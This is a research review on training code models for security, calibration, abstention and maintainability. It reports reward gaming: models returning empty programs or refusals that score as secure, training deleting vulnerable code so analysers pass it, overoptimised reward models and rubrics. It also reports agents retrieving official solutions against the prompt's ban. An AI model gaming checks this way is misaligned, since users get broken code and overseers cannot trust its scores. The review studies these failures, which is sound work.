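The classes are judgements made afterwards from the code and its history. They describe what went wrong during the work, but they can't show which part of training made the agent prone to it.

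### Habits from the training text

Faults follow the conventions of languages and libraries, as the training-text explanation predicts. For example, signature checks usually fail in Go but rarely in Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite a study by Tihanyi and colleagues, which found that at least 62% of 331,000 C programs from nine models were vulnerable, with only minor differences between models. Similar training text would explain this, although it is also easy to make dangerous mistakes in C.

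The framework also makes a large difference. Both agents in Ong and Vikati's study passed 92% to 96% of the tests of requested features in FastAPI but averaged only 73% to 75% in Next.js. About half of the difference came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, and the rest came from weaker code that the agents wrote. In two of three Next.js sessions, Claude Code's upload page accepted program files even though the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON, so the lack of a request can't explain that failure.

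But public code can't be the whole explanation. Claude Code protected passwords with the bcrypt library in every session, while Codex always used functions built into the language instead. Both choices are acceptable, but if the agents had only copied the most common practice, they should have made the same one. The difference probably comes from later training or the products' built-in instructions, though the two companies' pretraining data may also differ.

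### Are the tests at fault?

Measurement errors in security tests mostly make code look safer than it is. When Vero and colleagues ran the commercial scanner Snyk Code on 237 working programs written by o1, it missed 64 that their attacks had broken into. It flagged 25 others, of which 16 were false alarms. Five scanning tools found nothing in the 12 applications that Ong and Vikati tested.

Scanners can also rate broken code as secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested SVEN, a method for steering models towards safer code, on prompts altered to defeat it. The scanner CodeQL rated 66.3% of the output secure, but only 5.8% was both working and secure.

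Better tests have therefore found a larger security problem, while this explanation predicts they would find a smaller one. The explanation still has some merit in particular cases. For example, many companies limit login attempts with separate software in front of the application, so an application without its own limit isn't necessarily unprotected. The explanation is stronger for maintainability, where a high erosion score barely predicts whether the next change will succeed.

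### Does reasoning supply what the reward leaves out?

In October 2025 Veracode found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, passed 70% of the security tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which does not, passed 52%. No published information shows that OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for secure code. If it didn't, security improved a good deal without a reward, perhaps because reasoning helps a model identify risks it would otherwise miss.

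But OpenAI doesn't publish its rewards, and it may have used security tests in training. GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat are also separately trained models that may differ in more than reasoning, and the 18-point difference between them is about 14 tasks out of 80. Reasoning wasn't enough for other developers' models either. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, and it passed 59%. Veracode credits "reasoning alignment", in which a model checks and filters its output before answering, but the test measured only the final code.

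The subject of the reasoning may matter more than the amount. Ilya Kabanov found that asking models to reason harder did not make their code more secure, but having them write down the likely attacks first did. *SecPI* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote safer code from ordinary prompts after fine-tuning on 1,300 examples of reasoning about security. The change in their general coding ability ranged from a 6.8% loss to a 2% gain. These results suggest that the models could already reason about security but seldom did.

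### Does the quality rise with general ability?

If a quality improves whenever models become more capable, it may not need a reward of its own. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for this. They collected the scores of several dozen models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, called the first principal component (PC<sub>1</sub>). If *B* is the table of scores, the capability score of model *i* is

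$$\text{Capability}_i=(B\cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

The last step is to rank the models by capability and by the quality of interest, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the average correlation between ability benchmarks was 67.5%.

The results depend heavily on how researchers measure a quality. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts on which lower is better, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. A direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. If *c* is the stated confidence and *a<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then

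$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]$$

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it gets a worse score, 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, because it is less accurate.

The share of code that is both working and secure has the same defect. For the ten models whose two BaxBench scores Vero and colleagues print in full, the rank correlation between the share of code that works and the share that is both working and secure is about 0.9. If the second measure is replaced with the secure share of working code, the correlation falls only to about 0.8. So the more capable models' working code tended to be more secure too, at least in early 2025, but there were exceptions. For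 three of the four strongest models, just under 40% of working code was insecure, but for o1, which wrote the most working code, the figure was 50%, no better than for much weaker models. In *HardSecBench*, security was only weakly correlated with general coding ability.

Ren and colleagues also found that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability (82.2%), whereas sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, got worse (−66.8% on a scale where higher is better). They suggest distinguishing what a model knows from what it tends to do, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. It fits the evidence on code, where models often know about security but don't often use that knowledge.

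More recent results show that such correlations are unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety scores on misaligned behaviour for an original group of 21 models, but +0.07 for 19 added later. For all 40 it was −0.16, with an interval too wide to rule out the original result. Within individual organisations, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

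For honesty under pressure, the trend with scale has even changed direction. In the original MASK study, honesty fell as computing power rose. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, later compared MASK scores with three ability benchmarks and found positive correlations of 0.15 to 0.52, though the lowest could be due to chance. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in the 3.0 generation the larger model was slightly less sycophantic.

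If general ability alone controlled these qualities, the direction should not change from one set of models to the next. Developers' choices in later training are a more likely reason. Rewards may still matter, but a low correlation can't show that a missing reward is the cause, because bad habits or an unreliable test would also produce one.

### Which explanation fits which quality

The evidence that the missing reward is the cause is strongest for abstention. Shi and colleagues restored abstention in all but their smallest model by rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems. The exception suggests that abstention also depends on a model's ability.

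The best explanation for common weaknesses in short functions is a habit that models learned from the training text and that later training did not remove. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, because naming the weakness is often enough to prevent it. Missing protections, such as limits on login attempts, have more to do with what users request. In large projects, lack of skill is a bigger part of the problem, since even exact hints helped little and stronger models do better.

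Poor maintainability is also partly a measurement problem and partly default behavior, since short instructions made GPT-5.5's code much tidier. Missing knowledge can't explain lying on MASK, because the benchmark first establishes what the model believes. The instructions and pressure in the prompt contribute to the lying, but the evidence doesn't show whether a particular reward made models give in to them.

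A controlled experiment could settle the question for code. Researchers would train three copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same amount of reinforcement learning. They would reward the first copy for passing functional tests, the second for also passing security tests, and the third for also passing an equal number of extra functional tests. The third copy is needed because stricter tests of any kind might make a model more careful. The researchers would repeat the training with several random seeds, then give every copy the same new tasks, with and without a request for secure code, and compare what share of each copy's working code was insecure.

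If the missing reward is the cause, only the copy trained with security tests should start writing much more secure code when it isn't asked to. If the model lacks the knowledge, even that copy should improve little on tasks where the original model never wrote secure code, even when explicitly asked. If all three copies improve equally, security didn't need its own reward.

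## Can training that rewards the missing quality improve it?

Several research teams have trained models for security, calibration or tidy code, but without all the controls a decisive experiment would need. They used open-weight models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and most report gains on their own tests. The size of the gain depends on what is used to judge the quality and whether training also checks that the output works.

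### Learning from repaired code

The oldest of these methods trains a model to imitate repairs. Fixing a vulnerability produces an insecure and a secure version of the same code, which often differ by only a few tokens, such as a call that removes newlines from a log message. *Beyond Passing Tests* explains that scoring the model on the whole program during training dilutes that difference. Two early methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, therefore score the model only on the parts that the repair changed.

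SVEN, from 2023, learns a prefix without changing the model itself. The prefix is a set of numbers that the model processes before the prompt, and it influences everything the model writes. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, reports that prefix tuning raised the secure share of one small model's programs from 59% to 92%, but warns that it can make code less likely to work.

SafeCoder, from 2024, adds repairs of insecure code to the ordinary examples used for supervised fine-tuning. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeCoder's developers got only 465 suitable repairs from 145 million recorded code changes, and suggests that programmers avoid most insecure habits before they record a change. In *ProSec*'s tests, 43% of the code from a SafeCoder version of CodeLlama 7B was vulnerable, compared with 52% for the standard version.

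ProSec gets around the scarcity by using the model's own mistakes:

1. A general-purpose model rewrites ordinary coding tasks so that they invite a particular weakness.
2. The model in training attempts them, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers.
3. The same model repairs those answers with the analyser's findings in its prompt, and the analyser checks the repairs.
4. Preference training makes the repaired answers more likely and the vulnerable ones less likely.

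For harmless tasks, a second set of pairs favours the ordinary answer over the repaired one, so that the model doesn't learn to clean text that goes only to the programmer's own screen.

With both sets, the share of code with vulnerabilities fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama 7B. Scores on ordinary coding tests did not fall. Writing the tasks cost about $5 per type of weakness.

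The second set was essential. When Xu, Su and colleagues kept only a tenth of it, the share of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the model solved only 12% to 15% of ordinary tasks, down from about 43%. A model can therefore improve its score from a static analyser by becoming much worse at ordinary tasks.

### Two ways to combine the scores

Reinforcement learning allows a reward for both qualities at once. Let *f* be the share of functional tests that a program passes, and let *s* be 1 if a security check finds no fault and 0 if it finds one. The simplest joint reward is a weighted sum:

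$$r=(1-\lambda)f+\lambda s$$

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with λ = 0.5. A stricter rule gives a reward of 1 if the program passes every functional test and the security check, and 0 otherwise. Four versions of the logging function would receive the following rewards.

| Version | Tests passed | Security fault found | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Both must pass |
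|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and removes newlines | 100% | No | 1 | 1 |
| Removes newlines but loses accented letters | 80% | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| Works but allows forged entries | 100% | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0% | No | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rules give the first version the highest reward, but they differ when the model can't yet write it. The sum gives the near miss in the second row more than an empty function, while the strict rule gives both 0. This matters because many training methods compare each attempt with the others at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares several joint rewards and notes a similar problem with speed, where a correct but slow program can earn as little as a failed one under a strict reward.

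The sum has a different problem: it gives half marks for doing nothing. Suppose an honest attempt passes a share *w* of the tests on average and has a probability *v* of containing a security fault. It earns (*w* + 1 − *v*)/2 on average, which is less than ½ whenever *v* is greater than *w*. The model therefore earns more by giving up on any task where it is more likely to write a vulnerability than to pass a test.

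The earlier derivation, which showed that an unrewarded quality stays flat, also shows how strong a direct reward could be. Under the summed reward, working secure code earns 0.5 more than working insecure code. If the penalty for departing from the reference model has strength β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds that working code is secure by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. A habit found in 1% of working programs, such as cleaning log messages, would then appear in over 99% of them, though real training stops short of the optimum.

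Adding a security reward does not help if the security check finds no faults. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives a weight of 0.6 to function and 0.4 to security, with security scored by the Python checker Bandit. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found no faults in any program. A security score that adds the same 0.4 to every attempt does not affect which attempts training favours.

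Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, multiply the scores instead. They had 24,000 training tasks and considered functional tests for all of them too expensive. So their reward checks whether a new program still resembles what the model wrote before training:

$$r=1+v+\ell+v\,\ell\,(1+a)$$

The 1 is for correct formatting. The value of *v* is 2 if a trained vulnerability detector finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. The value of ℓ is 1 if the program's length has changed only moderately and as low as −2 if it has changed a lot, and *a* is the similarity in structure, from 0 to 1. A secure program of similar length with *a* = 0.8 scores 7.6, an insecure one scores 2, and an empty one scores −3. The formula removes the incentive to return an empty program, but a program can keep its original structure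 and still stop working.

### What the security rewards achieved

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned models on written reasoning that recalls the relevant security rules, then used reinforcement learning. A static analyser determined the reward on security tasks, and functional tests determined it on ordinary coding tasks. The same model trained on both kinds of task, but no single program had to pass both checks. Early in training, the model learned to give answers without code, which always counted as secure. The final reward is therefore 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for insecure code.

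After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure code rose from 40% to 98% on one benchmark and from 65% to 77% on another, both of which check only for security faults. On the Python part of CWEval, where code must also work, the score rose from 48% to 52%. All the published CWEval scores in that comparison are multiples of four, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that the model gained only one. Ordinary coding ability hardly changed, rising 2.5 points on one test and falling 2.1 on another. There is almost no evidence that the training produced more code that was both working and secure.

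Wu and colleagues trained three models and scored them on a combined measure that gives credit for working code only when it is also secure. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points. On CWEval alone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.4 points, but its pass rate on functional tests fell by about 4 points, and CodeLlama got slightly worse. Removing structural similarity from the reward made the code slightly safer but lowered the functional pass rate by another 5.6 points. A noisy detector may partly explain the small gains, since only 59% of its warnings were correct on existing collections of vulnerable and safe code.

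A reward based on running attacks against the program seems to work better. In FALCON, a system built by Le and colleagues, a language model writes short hostile scripts for each program. A script might send the logging function a message containing a newline, without stating what should happen. FALCON runs the script, records what the program does and applies 21 fixed detectors to the record. It discards scripts that never reach the program or that cause the apparent damage themselves. In training, a program loses its security score only if it crashes in a dangerous way or a detector finds a violation.

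Le and colleagues used the same sum and the same two Qwen models to compare FALCON with two other security scores. One came from REAL, an earlier method based on program analysis, and the other from a model trained to judge security. The table gives the share of held-out tasks for which the code both worked and was secure.

| Source of the security score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
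|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Program analysis and trained judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and program analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and trained judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

This is the best evidence that the choice of check matters, because everything else in the reward stayed the same. When the reward included attacks, the smaller model did about as well as the larger model trained on the other scores alone. When the check was program analysis or the trained judge, the smaller model's results got worse late in training while its reward kept rising.

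In a separate test of verdicts on CWEval, the analyser CodeQL caught 34% of insecure behaviour and raised false alarms on 18% of secure cases, while FALCON's fixed checks caught 97% and raised false alarms on 2%. The test supplied the attacks, so it measured how well FALCON judges an attack but not how often it generates the right one.

All six of these rewards included a security score, so the comparison has no model trained on functional tests alone. It shows that one security reward works better than another, but not how much any of them added to the final score.

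### Training agents on whole projects

The strict rule can also be used to filter training data. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model attempt features in real projects, kept the runs whose code passed both functional and security tests, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. On SusVibes, the share of tasks with working solutions rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share with solutions that were both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%.

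Most of that gain came from more solutions working. Of the working solutions, 4 of 24 were secure before training and 11 of 52 afterwards. Adding a second set of tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript changes the counts to 4 of 34 and 18 of 82, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study also has no comparison model trained on runs that only had to work. The trained model became much more useful, but the results don't show that its working code became safer.

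The tests take a lot of work to write because they have to detect the attack yet accept every reasonable defence against it. Tests that developers write alongside a fix often accept only the fix they chose. Wang and colleagues compared such tests with tests that an AI agent wrote to check only whether an attack succeeds. Both kinds rejected about 98% of vulnerable solutions, but the developers' tests also rejected 16.7% of secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the agent's tests. On 33 of 183 tasks, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution that the agents produced, so a strict reward would have given those solutions no credit.

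Training tasks also have to stop agents from looking up the answer. When the project's history and the internet were available, agents retrieved the official solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, although the prompt forbade it. Rewarding those solutions would have taught agents to retrieve them more often. Wang and colleagues deleted the history, removed installed copies of the project and blocked downloads. The resulting collection has 679 tasks, while some collections with only functional tests have tens of thousands.

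Automatic checks also slow training down. Liu and colleagues' analyser took so long to start that checking answers one at a time was impractical, so they packed many programs into one request and could then check thousands in under a minute. Attack-based rewards need a safe place to run hostile scripts, and someone has to write the detectors.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Calibration is much cheaper to reward, because the answer key that already decides whether an answer is right can also check the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduce RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

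$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Take an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of exactly *p*. That reward is *p*<sup>2</sup>, which grows with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the reward.

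The first term of the reward, the point for being right, is essential. With only the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0, the best possible score, while the honest 60% answer would average −0.24. Not every scoring rule could replace the squared error, either. With the logarithmic rule, which has no limit on its penalties, the honest 60% answer would average about −0.07 even with the point for being right, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

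Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with two useful paragraphs and several irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the useful paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is defined as before, and 0 is perfect.

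| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Within the training domain, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other kinds of questions, it halved the error, while the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training. An error of 0.21 is still large, meaning stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average.

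In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On questions outside mathematics, its error was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model. A version that began with a short round of fine-tuning had an error of 0.18 on those questions, but its accuracy on them fell from 47.8% to 43.8%.

RLCR answers averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, against 92 for the ordinary model, because the RLCR model also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty. Leaving out the analysis cut the length to 113 tokens and kept most of the benefit, with the error rising only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis barely helped, and its error was 0.34. The improvement came from the reward, and this comparison isolates the cause much more clearly than any of the security comparisons do.

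### Paying for "I don't know"

One way a developer can reward abstention is to give a fixed score for "I don't know" on every question, say 0.5, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model then scores higher on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, much as under the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. This could hold back learning, because a model that solves a hard problem 20% of the time would score higher by abstaining, and would stop producing the occasional right answers it might have learned from.

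The other way is to reward abstention only on questions known to have no answer, as Shi and colleagues did, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. Needless refusals then get no reward, but someone has to write the unanswerable questions and make sure they have no answer.

PurpCode had a similar problem with refusals of risky requests. A refusal earns 0.8 on a security task, so refusing has a higher expected reward than writing code whenever the chance of writing it securely is below 80%. To counter this, Liu and colleagues included harmless security questions on which a refusal earns nothing. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 96.8% of the questions on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 86.8%. Refusing a risky request is different from admitting ignorance, but the experiment shows that rewarding refusals need not make a model refuse too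 much, provided that training also penalises unnecessary ones.

### Rewarding code that is easy to change

*Beyond Passing Tests* found 124 studies that train models for some quality of code. Most target speed or security, and far fewer target maintainability. The maintainability studies clean up the training examples, have a language model judge the code, or reward code that scores well in an analyser.

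*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) introduced REAL, the method that supplied the program analysis in the comparison with FALCON. REAL combines functional tests with automatic checks of either security or maintainability, and the paper reports better function and quality than with prompting or fine-tuning. The maintainability check looks only for data-type errors in Python programs, such as treating text as a number, so passing it is little evidence that a colleague could follow the design. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a broader score from the checker Pylint, which also covers unused variables, unreachable code, style and complexity.

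Quality scores need to be combined with functional tests. When REAL rewarded only quality, the model produced empty programs or programs made of comments. An AI judge can instead bias the model toward longer answers, because judges tend to prefer them.

*Beyond Passing Tests* also reports its own experiment, which trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests with analyser findings. After training, the models' code had about 14 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, as counted by tools that overlap with those used in the reward. One model lost roughly 8 to 11 points on HumanEval+, an older functional test, and the other showed no clear change. Neither changed detectably on programming contests held after the models' training data ended. So the models may lose little ability to write working code, but the gain is mainly in what the analysers count.

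Rewarding a model for how well later changes to its code succeed would come closer to rewarding maintainability, but it would take a lot of computation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and the reward for each depends on how well an agent then makes three further changes, with four tries at each. That adds 96 agent runs to the original eight. Running a whole project's tests takes much less computation, yet *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that even this leads some developers to use signals that need less, such as similarity to a known solution.

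Even with 96 extra runs, the reward would be very noisy. Each original attempt would get 12 follow-up runs, and if about half of them succeed, chance alone gives the success rate a standard error of about 14 percentage points. When Pan and colleagues compared agents' working code with human code as a starting point for the next change, the agents' code did better by only 2.7 points. The reward would therefore mostly reflect luck unless the later changes were much harder or there were far more runs. Erosion is easier to measure, but it barely predicts whether the next change will succeed. Maintainability still lacks a measurement good enough to base a reward on.

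### What developers disclose

Developers also use such rewards outside experiments, as in K2-Horizon's training on abstention. But Olmo 3's published reward for code gives no direct credit for security or maintainability.

Test results can't show whether a security reward, better training text or more reasoning made a model's code safer if the developer, like OpenAI, doesn't publish its training rewards. To settle that, the developer would have to disclose which checks contributed to the reward, how much weight each had, and how the same model scored before and after it was trained with that reward.

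## Does such training cure the fault or hide it from the test?

A model that scores better on a security check after training may have learned to write secure code, or may have learned only to pass the check. For example, if the check for the logging function tests only for newlines, the model may learn to remove those but not carriage returns, which many programs also treat as line breaks.

Training has cured a fault if the improvement carries over to weaknesses, languages, detectors and situations that were absent from training, and has only hidden it if nothing improves except the score used in training. Researchers can tell the two apart with four tests.

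| Test | What the researchers do | What a mask would look like in the logging example |
|---|---|---|
| Second detector | Score the code with a check that training did not use | A carriage return still forges an entry |
| Held-out weakness | Test a weakness or language that training left out | The model cleans log messages but not HTTP headers |
| Joint scoring | Require each program to be both working and secure | The function is safe because it no longer logs the message |
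| Ordinary setting | Remove the signs that someone is testing | The model cleans messages in short exercises but not in a user's project |

Most results fall between curing the fault completely and only hiding it, so it is useful to measure how much of the improvement carries over to a new detector. This requires testing the same model without the training too, because a detector that finds many faults in the trained model's code might have found just as many before.

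### What a second detector finds

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, re-tested four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder involve training, CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens as it writes, and PromSec rewrites the prompt. Earlier evaluations had relied mainly on the static analyser CodeQL, and Dai and colleagues reproduced those results on the original tasks. They then applied the methods to two larger sets of more than 1,000 tasks each and added two analysers, Bearer and Bandit.

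For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SafeCoder's training, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the code secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. The model received roughly the same three scores before that training, so the gap between the analysers is not evidence that the training hid faults from CodeQL. The scores also show little benefit from the training on these tasks, though CodeQL could hardly have shown one because it already rated almost all the code secure. For another model, Mistral, Bandit rated the code less secure after SVEN's or SafeCoder's training than before.

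A single analyser can miss a serious flaw for a trivial reason. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on secure code generation, shows a login function that SVEN produced. The function loads a user-supplied token with a Python tool that can run any code hidden in the data. Bandit flags the function, but CodeQL finds nothing because it stops tracking the user's data inside an error-handling block.

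Dai and colleagues also read 44 of SVEN's programs themselves. Each of the three static analysers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Nearly half of the warnings from two language models used as judges were false, including one about secrets leaking through a log in a program that logged nothing. CodeQL missed even more in the Copilot study that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite.

A reward based on one analyser can't penalise flaws that the analyser misses. Liu and colleagues trained PurpCode partly on an analyser's verdicts, and its 14-billion-parameter version scored 98% on one security benchmark. *SecPI* reports that when code from a 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model was tested with CWEval's attacks, only 64.1% of the working code was secure. The two results involve different tasks and model sizes, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much the training hid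 flaws, but it does show that a 98% score from an analyser is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

### Secure code that no longer works

SVEN and SafeCoder look worse when researchers test security and function on the same program. Dai and colleagues did this with two sets of tasks. On the harder set, where even GPT-4o solved only 8.74% of tasks, both methods cut CodeLlama's rate of working code by more than half. For the worst combination of model and task set, the model failed 84% of the tasks it had previously solved after SafeCoder's training, and 77% after SVEN's.

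They then read DeepSeek-Coder's code in cases where a working program had become one that the analysers rated secure but that didn't work. SafeCoder had 20 such cases. In 12, the model had left out the vulnerable part, and in another five the code was still vulnerable but the analysers had missed it. SVEN had 69, of which about 52 were deletions and six were junk, such as the word "task" over and over. Earlier evaluations had missed this damage because they measured security on one set of tasks and function on another.

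*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reports a starker result for SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 64.8% of its output secure, but only 3.0% passed tests of both function and security. The comparison includes no model without this training, so it can't show that the training caused the failures. The paper also reports that 10.2% of the output passed those tests and satisfied every analyser, which is impossible if only 3.0% passed the tests. The analysers clearly overrate the code, but the exact rate of working, secure code is uncertain.

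Code can be made more secure without making it less functional. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which code must store a user's text in an HTTP header. A Qwen model's ordinary answer let an attacker add header lines. When the model was given descriptions of relevant weaknesses, its code blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate language settings such as "en-US, en", because it allowed only one language. The paper's tool, SecGent, tests each draft for security and function, and accepts a repair only if it improves one without harming the other. With SecGent, the model's code usually rejected only the dangerous line breaks.

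SecGent doesn't train the model, so its results are not evidence that training cures the fault. But with SecGent's help, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced working, secure code in 92.1% of its attempts on CWEval, so an unavoidable conflict between function and security is unlikely. The broken programs from SVEN and SafeCoder are better explained by the methods themselves, and perhaps by the small, old models that Dai and colleagues used to match the original studies.

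### Weaknesses and languages left out of training

*SecPI* makes the strongest case that training cures the fault. It fine-tuned four open-weight models on a stronger model's reasoning about security. Because the models learned by imitation, there was no security score for them to game. The training problems were all in Python, but the models also improved on tasks in other languages in CWEval, a benchmark that runs real attacks. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

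| Model | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B (distilled) | +5.3 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B (distilled) | +6.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B (distilled) | +4.5 | +18.5 |

Every model improved on both measures, which could not have happened if the training had only hidden the fault in Python. The training probably broke some programs too. If the share of working programs had stayed constant, the first column would equal that share multiplied by the second. For Llama, that share would have to be only 24%, which is implausibly low for a model of its size on short tasks.

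The developers also trained QwQ only on injection weaknesses, where outside input becomes part of a command, and tested it on memory errors, then did the reverse. The model improved in both tests, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gains. The two weaknesses need quite different defences, so a memorised repair for one would not fix the other.

The model's written reasoning suggests that a habit of listing possible attacks before writing code carried over, and this habit can help with any weakness the model can identify. Before training, QwQ often ignored security. When the developers asked it for a secure function that greets a user on a web page, it trimmed the spaces from the username, which doesn't stop an attacker from putting code in the name. After training, it listed possible weaknesses without being prompted, identified cross-site scripting and neutralised the input.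 Nearly all of its reasoning on the benchmarks now mentioned security, and it named the relevant weakness far more often.

*SecureVibe* (2026) reports that the gains carried over to larger programs and to weaknesses left out of training. Its test tasks include 78 from SusVibes, which cover 48 types of weakness absent from training, and 140 from BaxBench that involve log injection, resource exhaustion or unsafe file uploads. Log injection is an especially useful case because released models have hardly improved at preventing it. However, the paper counts a weakness as new if its CWE number is absent from the training data, and some weaknesses with different numbers have the same remedy. For example, removing line breaks prevents both log injection and HTTP response splitting, so training on one could teach the repair for the other.

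Commercial models show less sign of a general habit of writing secure code. In Veracode's tests, new models improved on cross-site scripting but hardly at all on log injection, as if they had learned to fix each flaw separately. This doesn't contradict the results from *SecPI*, because the models' developers may not have trained them for security in general.

### When training pushes a score too far

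A check that is useful at first can later become misleading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this effect in training on human preferences, where a learned reward model stands in for people. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers treated one "gold" reward model as the truth and trained another, imperfect one to imitate it. They then selected answers that scored well on the imitation, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked the answers' gold scores.

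The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the model writes many answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest, the gold score roughly follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α measures the initial benefit of optimisation and β measures how quickly the imitation's errors catch up. The peak is at *d* = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, drops to 0.75 at *d* = 3 and is back to zero at *d* = 4.

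Larger models started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but they were no safer than smaller ones. They reached the peak at about the same distance and had a similar gap between the two scores. The "true" score came from another model, so the experiment does not directly measure what people would have thought of the answers.

Training the reward model on more data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This square root rises by only about 40% as the data increase 500-fold. A plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well.

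Le and colleagues saw the same pattern in their smaller coding model when its reward included no attacks. A developer who watches only the reward would keep training past the best point.

Developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an AI judge, to reward qualities that no program can check. The usual reward is a weighted average:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets criterion *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward on easier ones. Suppose a rubric for the logging function gives a weight of 3 to cleaning the message and 1 each to five easier things, such as clear names and a comment. An unsafe function can still earn 5/8 of the reward, and a safe one that misses four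 of the easy criteria earns only 4/8. One remedy is to group criteria so that the model earns nothing for the group unless it meets all of them.

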